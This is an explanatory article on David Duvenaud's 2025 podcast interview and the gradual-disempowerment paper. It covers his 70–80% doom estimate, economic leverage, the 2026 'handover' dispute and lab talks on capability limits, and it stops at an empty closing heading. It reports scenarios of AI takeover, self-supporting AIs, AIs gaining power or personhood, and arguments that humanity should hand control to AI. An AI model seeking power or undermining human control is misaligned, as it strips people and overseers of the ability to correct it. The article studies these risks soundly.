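# David Duvenaud's forecasts on the 80,000 Hours Podcast: losing power to AI that does what it is told

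## The interview and the paper behind it

David Duvenaud is a professor of computer science at the University of Toronto. He used to lead a team at the AI company Anthropic that worked on "alignment evals", tests of whether an AI system does what its developers intend. In 2025 he talked with Rob Wiblin for about two and a half hours on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers with a large social impact. They discussed gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces them in many small steps, without a sudden takeover.

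The idea comes from a paper that Duvenaud and five co-authors published in January 2025. In the interview he defended it and added forecasts of his own, including a 70 to 80% chance of "doom" by 2100. People in the field call a person's stated probability of a catastrophic outcome from AI their p(doom). The number means little without that person's definition of doom. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

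Wiblin recorded the conversation on 21 August 2025, according to his post about it on the Effective Altruism Forum, and 80,000 Hours released it on 27 January 2026. "Now" in the episode therefore means August 2025. This applies to Duvenaud's mentions of OpenAI's attempt to retire its GPT-4o model "a couple of weeks ago" and a recent US executive order against "woke AI", and to his remarks on who can invest in AI companies and how people use chatbots.

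Duvenaud came to the subject partly by asking people at several AI labs how an aligned AGI, if they built one, would end up running the country. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a machine that can do all the work a person can do, and an aligned AI is one that faithfully follows the goals of the people or groups operating it. Even an obedient machine worried him, because he expected the government to ask for a version that never refuses its orders, and the labs to give in one way or another.

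Duvenaud called himself an amateur in history, sociology and economics, and hoped that specialists would feel baited into doing the job better. He said tenure gives him the freedom to work on something most people disagree with. His colleagues who expect AGI fairly soon have mostly left for the labs, and he finds many of those who stayed dismissive. His time at Anthropic prepared him well to judge what AI systems may do, but less well to judge how states and markets will respond, which is what most of his forecasts are about.

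### What the paper claims

Jan Kulveit of Charles University in Prague and Raymond Douglas of Telic Research led the work, according to The Decoder's *Study warns*. Their co-authors were Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and Duvenaud. Turan heads the forecasting platform Metaculus. Duvenaud says Krueger goes to a big machine-learning conference in a T-shirt that reads "Just don't build AGI". An eleven-page version appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2025 as a position paper, a format in which researchers argue for a view.

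The argument starts from the question of why economies, governments and cultures now serve people as well as they do. *Position*, the ICML version of the paper (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes two reasons. The first is that people have explicit means of control, such as voting and choosing what to buy. The second, which is less visible, is that these systems cannot run without people. A firm needs workers and customers, and a state needs taxpayers and soldiers. Being needed in these ways gives people leverage. Someone living on a universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, might be comfortable and still have no leverage of this kind.

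AI that replaces human labour and thinking removes the need for people, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the explicit controls to weaken as that need disappears. They add that AI can make existing faults worse, because a market or bureaucracy that already works against what people want will do so more effectively with a more powerful optimiser.

The website summary of *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how competition gradually takes power from humans, without any need for AI systems to plot. Machines become the better option for one function after another, including paid work, decision-making, art and companionship. Decision-makers come under pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who resist are eventually replaced by those who don't.

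Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who notice they are losing power may still be unable to use what remains to stop the loss, because losing influence in one of the three domains makes it harder to keep influence in the others. If voters try to protect human work by law, companies that profit from replacing workers have a reason to lobby against the law and sway public opinion, and each worker they replace leaves them richer and better able to do both. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to ensure that its citizens are represented. AI may also give that state unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, which makes it harder for citizens to organise. Since people would be losing influence in every domain they could use to defend themselves, Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss could become effectively irreversible.

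The reasoning gives a direction but doesn't establish how strong each link is. Through the same links, influence that people keep in one area might also help them keep it in others. For example, a government that still answers to its voters can tax AI profits and spend the money on keeping those voters independent. Kulveit and colleagues are accordingly cautious, writing that the process "could" end in catastrophe and poses a "substantial risk". In his forum post, Wiblin describes the paper more boldly, as an argument that AI able to do all human work "inevitably" disempowers humanity.

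The future Duvenaud thinks most likely also differs from the purely gradual case in the paper. He expects gradual disempowerment to advance partway, perhaps until machines make up much of the military, and then a faster loss of control through a coup, a failure of alignment or some new kind of regime. He told Wiblin that the paper's point was that people could lose control even without such a sudden event.

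### Why aligned AI does not settle the matter

Wiblin opened the interview by asking Duvenaud to imagine that researchers had made big breakthroughs in alignment, "maybe around 2028". Duvenaud answered that even with AGIs aligned to particular people or groups, civilisation might head towards outcomes no one wants, probably something like growth for growth's sake. He gave no date of his own for AGI or for solving alignment.

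Duvenaud's simple example was clickbait. Viewers of short videos may know that they are wasting their time and regret it afterwards, and the producers know what they are making. But a producer who switches to long educational programmes loses views. If every producer had an aligned AI, each AI would help its owner compete for attention, and the competition would continue with more skill on all sides. The problem would persist even though every AI obeyed its owner, because it comes from the market's incentives, which no single producer can change.

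Wiblin added the example of war, which leaves both sides worse off than if they had settled on the same terms without fighting. His other example was addictive drugs, where market forces push towards both better treatment and more addictive products. Duvenaud also gave the examples of a world war that everyone can see coming and companies that grow more bureaucratic even though everyone has watched it happen before.

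These cases show that the pattern exists, but they are weaker evidence about its size, since people have long lived with clickbait and bureaucracy without losing control of their societies. The argument for disempowerment also depends on people losing leverage. Duvenaud said AI would both strengthen the forces that already push towards outcomes nobody endorses and remove some of the safeguards that have kept those forces in check. He also corrected Wiblin's description of the paper as a story of humans against AIs. He said it is about whether institutions serve people, and how they will do so less once AIs take over more of the work inside them.

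Duvenaud himself raised the best objection to all this. AIs that are loyal to people and good at forecasting can warn them of what is coming, help them choose which ideas to adopt, and help them keep their governments in line. He called this "the biggest reason for hope". He later suggested that a politician who wanted some costly joint measure would find it easier to win support if everybody trusted the same neutral models and those models predicted disaster without it.

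One of his two doubts was that people can see a problem and still be unable to act on it together. He pointed to the AI industry, where the heads of labs became convinced that AI was an existential risk and each decided to join the race in order to matter. He said OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all exist because the people one would hope to see cooperating on this failed to get along.

He also doubts that governments and companies will let ordinary people have AIs that are fully loyal to them. Almost everyone wants an AI to refuse to help with a bomb, but people may disagree about whether it should help organise a very effective protest. Duvenaud expects governments to have AIs that do whatever they are told, and everyone else to get "hobbled civilian versions". Much would then depend on AI constitutions, the written principles a developer trains a model to follow, such as Anthropic's constitution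 or OpenAI's Model Spec.

Wiblin described a way better coordination might still save the situation, in which rival states could inspect an AI hegemon (a single power strong enough to set the rules for everyone else) and then trust it to enforce an agreement between them. Duvenaud agreed that the ability to coordinate will improve. But people now have a lot of influence and coordinate badly, and he expects their influence to shrink as coordination gets better. He did not claim to know whether they would keep enough influence to shape the final arrangement. He also did not claim to know whether good advice or competitive pressure will prove stronger in the long run, and said that this uncertainty was one of the paper's central claims.

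### What he expected, and when

Duvenaud gave a specific year for only one of his expectations. For the others, he used phrases such as "in the short run" or "eventually", or gave no timing, so the grouping below is approximate.

| Time | Expectation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100 | Almost everything Duvenaud values is gone | His estimate: 70 to 80% |
| Around 2028 | Researchers make big breakthroughs in alignment | Wiblin's hypothetical, not a forecast by Duvenaud |
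| Near term, no date | Most goods and services become much cheaper, and services improve | Duvenaud, no probability |
| Near term, no date | Politicians lean on AI advisers, and promise to protect jobs without any workable means of slowing automation | Duvenaud, no probability |
| Near term, no date | Governments pass laws on what AI constitutions and system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives) must contain | Duvenaud, no probability |
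| "For the foreseeable future" | At least once a month, someone tries to set up an AI that supports itself, for instance with its own bitcoin wallet | Duvenaud, no probability |
| Long term, no date | AIs gain legal personhood or power in practice | Duvenaud, no probability |
| Long term, no date | People compete with machines for land, energy or some other basic resource | Duvenaud, no probability |
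| Long term, no date | People cede political control to AIs completely | Duvenaud, no probability |

Duvenaud expects the cheaper goods and better services to be very good for the average person in the short run. He thinks people may live very well for a long time after losing much of their power, so good early years would not count against his forecast.

### How people responded

Most of the public argument has been about the paper. Wiblin said some people thought it had identified an underrated problem, some found its scenarios very unlikely, and some found them likely but not necessarily bad. He was unsure which view he held. Near the end of the interview he added another response, that some faster disaster would come first. Duvenaud partly accepts this. He still thinks research on sudden loss of control is badly underfunded, and he thinks the slower problem is more neglected but much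 harder to make progress on.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, belongs with the first group. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), he was glad to finally see a formal attempt at an argument he had been trying to make for some time "with little success". He expects that things could also go wrong earlier and faster, especially if the first attempt at aligning a superhuman AI fails. But he considers gradual disempowerment a major part of the problem even if humanity survives those dangers, and he knows of no good solution.

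Readers discussing the review on the forum LessWrong debated whether alignment is enough. One wrote that the current technical plans are necessary but not sufficient, because no one knows what to do next even if they fully succeed. Another thought this was inaccurate and brought up corrigible AI, which lets people correct it or shut it down. Their disagreement resembles the one between Duvenaud's hope and his doubts, since corrigible AI is useful only to people who still have the power to correct it.

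*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a more sceptical treatment, groups the paper with other gradual scenarios that assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people steadily lose power. That assumption is fair to question, because mass unemployment and political unrest might themselves interrupt the advance. 80,000 Hours' article *Gradual disempowerment* acknowledges disagreement over how serious the problem is and uncertainty about what anyone could do, but still recommends that more people work on clarifying it.

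The idea reached a general audience in October 2026, when CBS News published Shaun Raviv's *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*. Raviv reported that researchers think the time to prepare is now, and one of them called gradual disempowerment "a civilization-scale problem".

There are few published responses to the episode itself. Wiblin's forum post announces the interview with a summary and extracts, so it shows how 80,000 Hours presented the interview but not how listeners judged it. Duvenaud gave his personal estimates seven months after the paper first appeared, and the reviews and news reports on the paper were not written to assess them, so the attention the paper has received does not show that people agree with those estimates.

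## The estimate of 70 to 80% by 2100

Near the end of the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin asked Duvenaud to split his probability of doom between acute and gradual disempowerment. Duvenaud put the chance of doom at "something like 70% to 80%". By doom he meant that almost everything he values would be gone by 2100, and that the forces in charge of civilisation would not be working towards anything he expected to be valuable. People might not be dead, but they might have had to become "uploads", digital copies of their minds, with each person reduced to a poor copy that nobody ever runs.

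Duvenaud's estimate of 70 to 80% covers every route to a bad outcome by 2100, including an ordinary failure of alignment, so it is not the probability of gradual disempowerment alone. He never said how much of the estimate comes from each route. The estimate is also not conditional on AI being aligned, although much of the interview took that for granted.

In the future Duvenaud considers most likely, people lose some control gradually and then lose more of it faster. Wiblin's question may have no clear answer in that case. For example, if a coup succeeds because machines have already replaced the soldiers who might have refused to join it, the final loss is sudden, but the gradual loss made it possible.

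Duvenaud expects a long comfortable period before land or energy becomes scarce again, which doesn't fit easily with a date of 2100. He didn't say how long that period would last. For his estimate to make sense, the scarcity would have to arrive within 75 years, a faster disaster would have to come first, or the direction of events would have to be clear by 2100 even if people were still comfortable.

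### What separates 70% from 10%

Wiblin asked how far the figure would fall if Duvenaud approved of a future full of intelligent beings doing things he doesn't now find beautiful. Duvenaud said it would fall to 5 or 10%. For him, the remaining danger was a stable hegemon that mostly gets its values wrong, a fear he associated with the economist Robin Hanson.

The two answers differ by 60 to 75 percentage points, which is the probability of futures in which competition continues and more competitive successors replace people. Duvenaud counts these futures as doom partly because he expects the successors to care about growth and "nothing important". He would also almost call it doom if he, his family and most of humanity died, even if the successors were having a good time. He described this attitude as parochial.

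The figures also put a minimum on how likely he must think it is that competition wins. If his two cases cover every route to doom, then:

chance of doom = chance of a bad hegemon + (chance that competition wins × share of those futures he counts as doom)

If the left side is 70 to 80% and the hegemon term is 5 to 10%, the product in brackets must be 60 to 75%. The share cannot be more than 1, so the chance that competition wins must be at least 60%. That chance must be higher if some of those futures turn out well, which he gives a small chance.

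The two cases may not cover every possibility. Wiblin said that, on the more generous view, the only really bad outcome would be extinction or the destruction of complex life, and Duvenaud agreed. But Duvenaud's 5 to 10% covered only the hegemon, with no separate allowance for a war or an engineered disease that left no successors, although he is very worried about bioweapons.

Duvenaud later gave another explanation for the high figure. When Wiblin asked whether society would handle open-source AI, which people can run and modify themselves, reasonably well, he said "Not really", and that this was probably why his p(doom) was so high. He expects governments to use the danger of bioweapons to justify excessive control. His estimate would fall "substantially" if someone found a way to give everyone AI that serves its user but refuses to help with terrorism. This explanation is hard to reconcile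 with the earlier breakdown, because a government with too much control over AI is more like a hegemon than like runaway competition. The two are consistent only if competition drives governments to take that control, which Duvenaud believes.

Under these definitions, Duvenaud's figures can't be compared with most other people's. Axios puts Elon Musk at around 20%, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at 10 to 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at 10 to 25% for a "catastrophic outcome", but doesn't give each person's definition. Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, uses p(doom) to mean human extinction and writes that many people in San Francisco put it at 10% or higher. Someone could consistently accept 10% for extinction and Duvenaud's 70% for doom, because his definition is much wider. His lower figure leaves out worlds in which people die out and machines flourish,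 so it isn't an extinction estimate either.

Duvenaud also discussed disempowerment on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, in the episode *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover*. The show notes cover property rights, culture and forecasting but give no probability, so they are no evidence that his estimate has changed.

### Whether losing control would be bad

Most of the estimate therefore depends on a moral judgement. Duvenaud accepted Wiblin's description of him as an anti-realist, someone who thinks there are no moral facts independent of what minds value. He wants something like existing humans to decide what happens to the rest of the universe. If they decided to fill it with machine minds, a civilisation that still served them would do so. Wiblin granted that people might lose control and still, by coincidence, get what they would have wanted. "But why leave it to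 chance?" he asked, and Duvenaud agreed.

Some of what people care about would survive competition, since any successful being will probably see, communicate and remember. Duvenaud worries about things that give no competitive advantage, such as children's laughter, the family farm and particular languages. He also thinks people care more about the distant future than they first suppose. He might feel relaxed about another race running the Earth in a thousand years, until he asks himself what day it would kill or replace his descendants.

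Wiblin raised the moral realist's objection that if moral facts exist, machines might discover them and act on them without human approval. Locking in today's morality might be a mistake, as locking in the science of the year 1000 would have been. Duvenaud called the usual picture of moral progress a "moral optical illusion". People judge past societies by present values, so older societies look worse. By those same values, future societies should also look worse the further ahead they are. He added that even if realism is true, successors shaped by competition would by default care about growth, just as evolution is not guided by morality.

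The second reply is stronger because a realist can accept it. The first complicates his forecast, because if later values always look alien to earlier people, some of what he would count as loss by 2100 is the kind of change every past generation went through. His threshold of "almost everything" excludes ordinary drift, but he didn't say how to distinguish that drift from doom.

Wiblin also raised the interests of AIs. They may come to have preferences and wellbeing while people keep using them as tools forever, in which case someone who cares about everyone's welfare might want AIs to take power. Duvenaud found this coherent, but thought it would be a happy coincidence if giving up control were also the best thing to do. Human civilisations have produced slavery, and an AI civilisation might create lesser AIs to exploit. That is a good reason to doubt that AIs would rule kindly, but people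 could still mistreat AIs if they stayed in charge, and Duvenaud called such mistreatment "absolutely a real danger".

Duvenaud described himself as "pretty morally confused" and said that with more thought he might become much happier about self-replicating probes taking over the universe. For now he prefers to set aside the futures in which whoever is alive will be happy anyway, because nothing people do now matters in those. This is a sensible way to choose what to work on, but it doesn't make the bad futures more likely. If he changed his mind about the successors, most of the 60 to 75 points could drop out of his estimate.

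### The dispute over handover

In late 2026, people in the AI industry began to argue publicly about "handover", the view that humanity should give AI control of its future. Teslo describes the result as a civilisation whose people are comfortable but no longer decide where it is going. She quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would rather let a fully aligned godlike AI "choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". Teslo asks how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent, and when most of humanity would consent.

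She distinguishes handover from successionism, which accepts or even welcomes human extinction if something better follows. Successionists are the ones who would dispute Duvenaud's 60 to 75 points. Alexander's godlike AI would be a hegemon, and if its values were good, Duvenaud would not call the result doom. He wants human values to rule forever, but thinks that in a good future machines will probably make most decisions, as long as people would approve if asked. He objects to giving power to AIs that are still competing, because competition would keep changing their values.

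Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said in a lecture at Harvard in October that there is a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people agree that this is inevitable, not that it is good, and he urged his audience to reject the idea. Ball (2026) adapted the lecture into an essay, *The Silent Consensus*, which he labeled as his own view.

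A week after the essay, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said Mills had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by the story. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

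Amodei's distinction is clear enough for a single task, but gradual disempowerment results from many such tasks combined. A company can sincerely oppose handover and still sell the products that bring it about. Connor Williams (2026) questions Amodei's sincerity in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, but Duvenaud's forecast depends more on whether the labs have a workable alternative.

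Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks they don't. Not building superintelligent AI is the only plan he knows of that avoids handover and isn't at least as bad as handover. The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes keeping people in control through monitoring, with aligned AIs staying ahead of misaligned ones. Mowshowitz points out that even this would need a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

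### Whether competition beats coordination

A cap would require rivals to cooperate, and Duvenaud thinks competition will probably win "at the top level". He pointed out that many empires have tried to lock in their values and all of them failed. In Rome, for example, new religions grew up inside the empire. Similarly, the human body has an immune system to police its own cells, but people still get cancer. A world government would also have to control a global culture that nobody currently steers. He argued that each new layer of organisation adds another level at which the parts can compete.

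Wiblin had the opposite intuition. He expected either one group to take over completely or the main powers to agree to divide the resources of space, because they could see that fighting would destroy them. He noted that political units have merged into fewer, larger ones over time. If the United States and China stayed roughly equal, they might split the Earth between them and disempower everyone else.

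Duvenaud's analogies support a claim about the very long run better than one about 2100. Rome lasted for centuries before it fell. A hegemon that took power in 2050 would need to last only fifty years to determine what the world looks like in 2100. A human body often keeps cancer in check for about as many years as remain until then. Duvenaud also borrowed the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's idea of "locusts", settlers who win the race into space by burning resources as fast as they can, but that idea concerns an even more distant future.

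He said that he had "very weak intuitions" on the question and that no one should take his answer very seriously. Yet his figures imply at least a 60% chance that competition wins. Someone closer to Wiblin's view might put that chance at 30%, and competition could then add at most 30 percentage points to their total. The rest would depend on how often a hegemon or a treaty turns out badly. They couldn't reuse Duvenaud's 5 to 10% for that, because he gave it while expecting competition to win.

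His most recent evidence was the AI labs, whose leaders saw the danger and still failed to work together. The labs' record since then is more mixed. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that rival labs could use to agree on limits. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reported that he did so when many in the industry were alarmed by a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a report on AI speeding up AI research. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then called on labs to agree on limits to how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards in place before each increase, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

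Pachocki's yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next fragment of text after its initial training. Lower scores are better. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the logarithm of OpenAI's score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematical problems. Labs would not pass a first limit until they reached a concrete milestone in monitoring AI behaviour.

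Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own curve, but noted that each lab tests on its own code, so their scores aren't comparable. He also warned that a cap on initial training would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards high-scoring outputs, and that this "may be a more dangerous path". OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 models show the difficulty, as their scores are almost the same but Anthropic's internal index of capability puts them at 127 and 142.5. In his post, Kaplan also raised the idea of placing outside evaluators inside labs.

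Rival labs are at least discussing terms in public. OpenAI also paused work on its top models in September, at what Altman and Brockman called "a real competitive cost", so competition doesn't determine every decision. But the labs haven't agreed on anything yet, and they don't share a measure. Even a limit that worked might not address the slower problem, because AI could replace workers and soldiers without being far beyond human ability.

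### How anyone could score the forecast

Nobody can score Duvenaud's forecast about 2100 for decades, and the score would depend on what he would value when he saw the outcome. Even then, a single outcome would be weak evidence of whether 75% was reasonable. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he described two projects that might provide evidence sooner.

One was the Gradual Disempowerment Index, which his co-authors Deger Turan and Jan Kulveit were developing with others. They wanted to turn the worry into concrete questions that experts and skilled forecasters could assign probabilities to. At the time, Duvenaud said, anyone who disagreed had to write a paper or come on a podcast.

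Good forecasting questions are hard to find. Duvenaud suggested tracking the rate of sexually transmitted diseases. A sharp fall might mean that people had become isolated and spent their lives in virtual reality, but it might also mean that public health had improved or that people had found better relationships in virtual worlds. The share of GDP that goes to humans looks like a more direct measure, but using it would give people and machines a reason to fight over who counts as human. If human-AI hybrids counted, the human share could be high while ordinary people received very little.

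Comfort is also a poor guide. Duvenaud compared people to a turkey that takes the farmer's daily feeding as evidence of goodwill. A more useful measure might be whether governments and companies change course when most people object. To build this measure, researchers would have to define what a group wants and estimate what would have happened otherwise, which Duvenaud considers among the main obstacles.

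In the other project, Duvenaud was working on historical language models with a few people, including Alec Radford, one of the creators of GPT. They were trying to train one model only on text written up to 1930, and others on text up to 1940 and 1950. Researchers could give the 1930 model real headlines from 1940 and check what probability it assigned them. They could adjust their prompts and other supporting tools until the forecasts improved, then use the same tools with a model trained on text up to 2025 to forecast headlines from 2035.

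Asking for free text avoids a problem with ordinary forecasting questions. People usually ask about a past event because something happened, so the question gives the model a clue. Duvenaud said he wouldn't worry about Lithuania invading Canada until a visitor from the future asked him about it. With free text, the model has to spread its probability over every possible headline, so it can't rate every dramatic event as likely. But wording then affects the score. If newspapers give a future president a new nickname, a model that doesn't predict the nickname can score badly even if it predicted the events.

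The biggest practical difficulty was keeping later knowledge out of the old text. A document dated to the 1930s that mentions genetic engineering probably has the wrong date. Language models can help find such errors, but Duvenaud called the problem the approach's Achilles heel. The team was still using small models, and Wiblin noted that there may not be enough old text to train a very capable one.

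Duvenaud's examples looked about ten years ahead. To match the distance from 2025 to 2100, researchers would have to ask the 1930 model about 2005. Accurate answers would still be limited evidence, because Duvenaud expected history to speed up and become harder to predict. He hoped that back-testing would at least show which kinds of prediction deserve confidence.

He most wanted conditional forecasts of what would happen if governments adopted a policy or agreed to coordinate. Old newspapers help less with these because they record only what followed the choices governments actually made.

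## The forecast that people lose economic leverage

Duvenaud's economic forecast is easier to check than his estimate for 2100, because its early steps would show up in hiring and pay. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said people would first become uncompetitive as workers. Investors would then see no return in human skills and would fund machines instead of institutions such as universities. People would live on income from capital or a UBI. This would begin the long comfortable period he expected, which would end once the machine economy had doubled enough times to make land or energy scarce again.

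Kulveit and colleagues call it "relative disempowerment" when people stay rich but lose economic influence, and "absolute disempowerment" when they struggle to meet basic needs. If people start with all of the economy's income, and their income grows tenfold while the economy grows a thousandfold, they end up ten times richer but with 1% of the total.

Kulveit and colleagues expect investment in skills to fall even before machines can do the work. A student who expects AI to take over accounting has less reason to train as an accountant, and a shortage of good accountants gives firms another reason to automate. Workers may get no early warning from their wages. In one path they illustrate, inspired by simulations from the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise at first and collapse shortly before full automation.

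### Why a worse worker can still find work

Economists often answer such forecasts by pointing to the "lump of labour fallacy", the mistaken belief that the amount of work is fixed. Duvenaud agreed that there is always more to do. He also accepted the principle of comparative advantage, that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

Suppose a machine can produce 100 designs or 20 reports in an hour, and a person can produce one design or two reports. If the person writes two reports, the machine saves six minutes, enough for ten more designs. At $3 a design, the person's hour is worth $30 to the machine's owner. The person could earn only $3 an hour making designs alone, so any hourly wage between $3 and $30 leaves both better off.

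Duvenaud replied that employing people also has costs. Firms don't want to hire 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour, and he expects adults to look similarly unreliable beside machines. Supervision, delays and mistakes all reduce what an employer can offer:

highest hourly wage = (machine time saved × value of machine time) − cost of using a person

| Situation | Machine time saved | Value of a machine-hour | Cost of using a person | Highest hourly wage |
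|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra costs | 6 minutes | $300 | $0 | $30 |
| Some supervision | 6 minutes | $300 | $10 | $20 |
| Machine time becomes cheaper | 6 minutes | $150 | $10 | $5 |
| Machines write reports ten times faster | 36 seconds | $300 | $10 | −$7 |

If supervising the person costs $10, hiring them still makes sense. If machine time halves in value, the person can find work but may not be able to live on the pay. If machines write reports ten times faster, the employer loses $7 even if the person works for nothing. Duvenaud's reply therefore holds when involving a person costs more than the machine time saved is worth, but fails when machine time is scarce and people are easy to work with.

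The cost of using a person will vary a lot between jobs. Duvenaud thinks choosing a human surgeon will one day seem as irresponsible as letting a child operate on Take Your Kid to Work Day. If a person adds one percentage point to the chance of a $100,000 mistake, that alone adds $1,000 to the cost of using them. A gardener adds much less risk, and some customers will pay extra for a human singer or carer. AI could also make people cheaper to employ by checking their work. Kulveit and colleagues mention costs that employers bear for people but not for machines, such as minimum wages and social security contributions. Governments could change those costs.

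Wiblin thought the economists' objections mainly delay the outcome. Once firms have redesigned their factories and offices around AI, a person may slow everything down. He and Duvenaud agreed that machines will fully replace human labour in the long term, but neither said how long people would remain worth hiring.

### Who receives the profits

Wiblin then raised the stronger objection that if people own the AIs, the profits go to people, who could be richer than ever without working. Duvenaud liked the idea of building such protections but thought they were more fragile than they look.

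He compared future owners to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned the land and had political connections, but they mostly missed out on a huge new source of wealth. As far as he understood, they became slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country grew much richer.

The history fits a relative decline better than an absolute one. Many landowners profited from industrialisation through coal under their estates, canals and rents from growing towns. Farm rents fell sharply only after the 1870s, when cheap imported grain pushed down prices. In the twentieth century, heavy death duties broke up many estates, which is closer to Duvenaud's worry that the state will no longer have much reason to protect owners. But many aristocratic families stayed rich for generations after industrialists overtook them, so ownership can protect people for a long time.

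Duvenaud's next reason was that future owners would neither produce anything nor make the decisions. A few "legacy humans" might hold legal title to an economy hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's, without understanding it. He wasn't sure that those running it would keep respecting the owners' property rights. People who lose their savings today can usually earn more, but they may never recover if their labour has no value.

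Wiblin suggested that AIs might eventually win legal personhood and own property themselves, and Duvenaud agreed. He thinks it would be unstable for the most productive beings to stay powerless forever. If AIs could own property, even slightly higher returns could increase their share of wealth substantially over time. For example, if AIs began with 1% of all wealth and earned 10% a year while people earned 5%, and both reinvested all their earnings, AIs would own half after about 99 years.

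Duvenaud called this one of the "fuzzier parts" of his account. He said people could plausibly collect a small rent forever, and he had no "slam-dunk story" for why they couldn't. This is a large concession, because in an economy a thousand times today's size, 0.1% of output would equal everything the world produces now. The early period could then last indefinitely, unless something people need became too expensive.

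### When land or energy runs short

A thousandfold expansion takes about ten doublings. The economy would need more than 230 years to grow that much at 3% a year, or about fifty years if it doubled every five. Duvenaud didn't give a growth rate or say how large the economy would have to be before scarcity began. Growth would probably have to be far faster than it is now for scarcity to contribute much to his estimate for 2100.

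Duvenaud imagined a small group of people living on an acre of land. The rest of society might come to see them as "criminally decadent", because the same land and energy could run millions of virtual beings that it considered more deserving. Rising prices would hurt tenants first. Owners would become richer on paper, so the main danger to them would be taxes or confiscation. He pointed out that people already defend property taxes for pushing older owners out of houses larger than they need.

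Wiblin doubted that machines would bother, since the Earth is tiny compared with the resources of space. He expected people would already have secured a permanent share of it. Duvenaud asked who could make such a promise. A monkey living beside a city might be safe if one government protected the forest, but not if each new neighbour could take a little more land. Wiblin's point about space shows that protecting people would take relatively few resources, but they would still need someone able to enforce the agreement.

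A guaranteed income has a similar weakness. Wiblin noted that if every new child qualified for one, the cost could grow without limit, and Duvenaud agreed that unrestricted reproduction would be unstable in the long run. He feared a badly designed rule that would force families to have as many children as possible to keep their share.

### Davidson's response

Tom Davidson, who has also studied how small groups could use AI to stage coups, challenged the paper's economic argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He accepts that people will stop earning wages, but says a small fraction of them will still own capital, which AI can invest for them. If AIs earn no wages, he argues, all income goes to human owners.

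If AIs do earn wages, Davidson expects those wages to fall close to the cost of running the AIs, because more computing power can quickly supply more AI workers. The AIs would then have little to save. If they earned more, governments could tax their income at over 50% and give the money to people. To avoid relying on new handouts every year, he also suggests that the state give everyone money from AI taxes, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns.

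He thinks culture and politics would largely follow purchasing power. AIs might make most films and books, but people with money would still decide what sold. Those who chose things that helped them flourish would gain status, and others would copy them. Rich people and officials with truthful AI advisers could also push for decisions that served them. Davidson agrees that governments may lose their reason to look after ordinary citizens, and he expects power to concentrate among a few owners, executives and officials. But if alignment is solved, he doesn't see why this small group would compete so hard that its members lost power too. He guessed that outcome was ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

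Davidson also argued that people could respond to a gradual problem as it appeared, with AI's help, and that handing decisions to aligned AI might be very good for them. He then tried to make the best case against his own view. Companies might stop offering truthful AI because customers preferred flattery, and governments might prefer AI that justified their rivalries, so warnings would reach too few people. He found this "more convincing than I expected", but still didn't consider it a major threat.

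Kulveit answered in the comments that income from shares or taxes makes people depend more on the state, which enforces property rights and collects the tax. He noted that Britain still collects revenue in the king's name, although the king has little say in how the government spends it. Davidson objected that property already depends on the state. A reply on Kulveit's behalf was that this dependence becomes more dangerous once people have no wages to fall back on.

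Kulveit also disputed the point about culture, arguing that culture shapes what customers want. He gave the example of people in India and Pakistan who have little money but can influence what Elon Musk thinks through anonymous accounts. Davidson replied that people would own the AIs producing the culture. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud accepted that human spending could sustain a market for human-friendly culture, but he expected that market to be tiny compared with a machine economy that could overrun it.

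Another objection was that competition wouldn't necessarily push AI wages down to running costs, since some companies earn more than their costs and grow by reinvesting the difference. Davidson conceded that AI wages probably wouldn't fall that far, but he still expected them to come close.

Davidson makes a good case that some people will stay rich. His case is weaker for people who own nothing, because they would need a government to tax and redistribute after they had lost much of their ability to pressure it. He and Duvenaud disagree less about most people's economic prospects than it first appears. Davidson's investment scheme would help if governments set it up while workers still had leverage.

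### What the 2026 figures show

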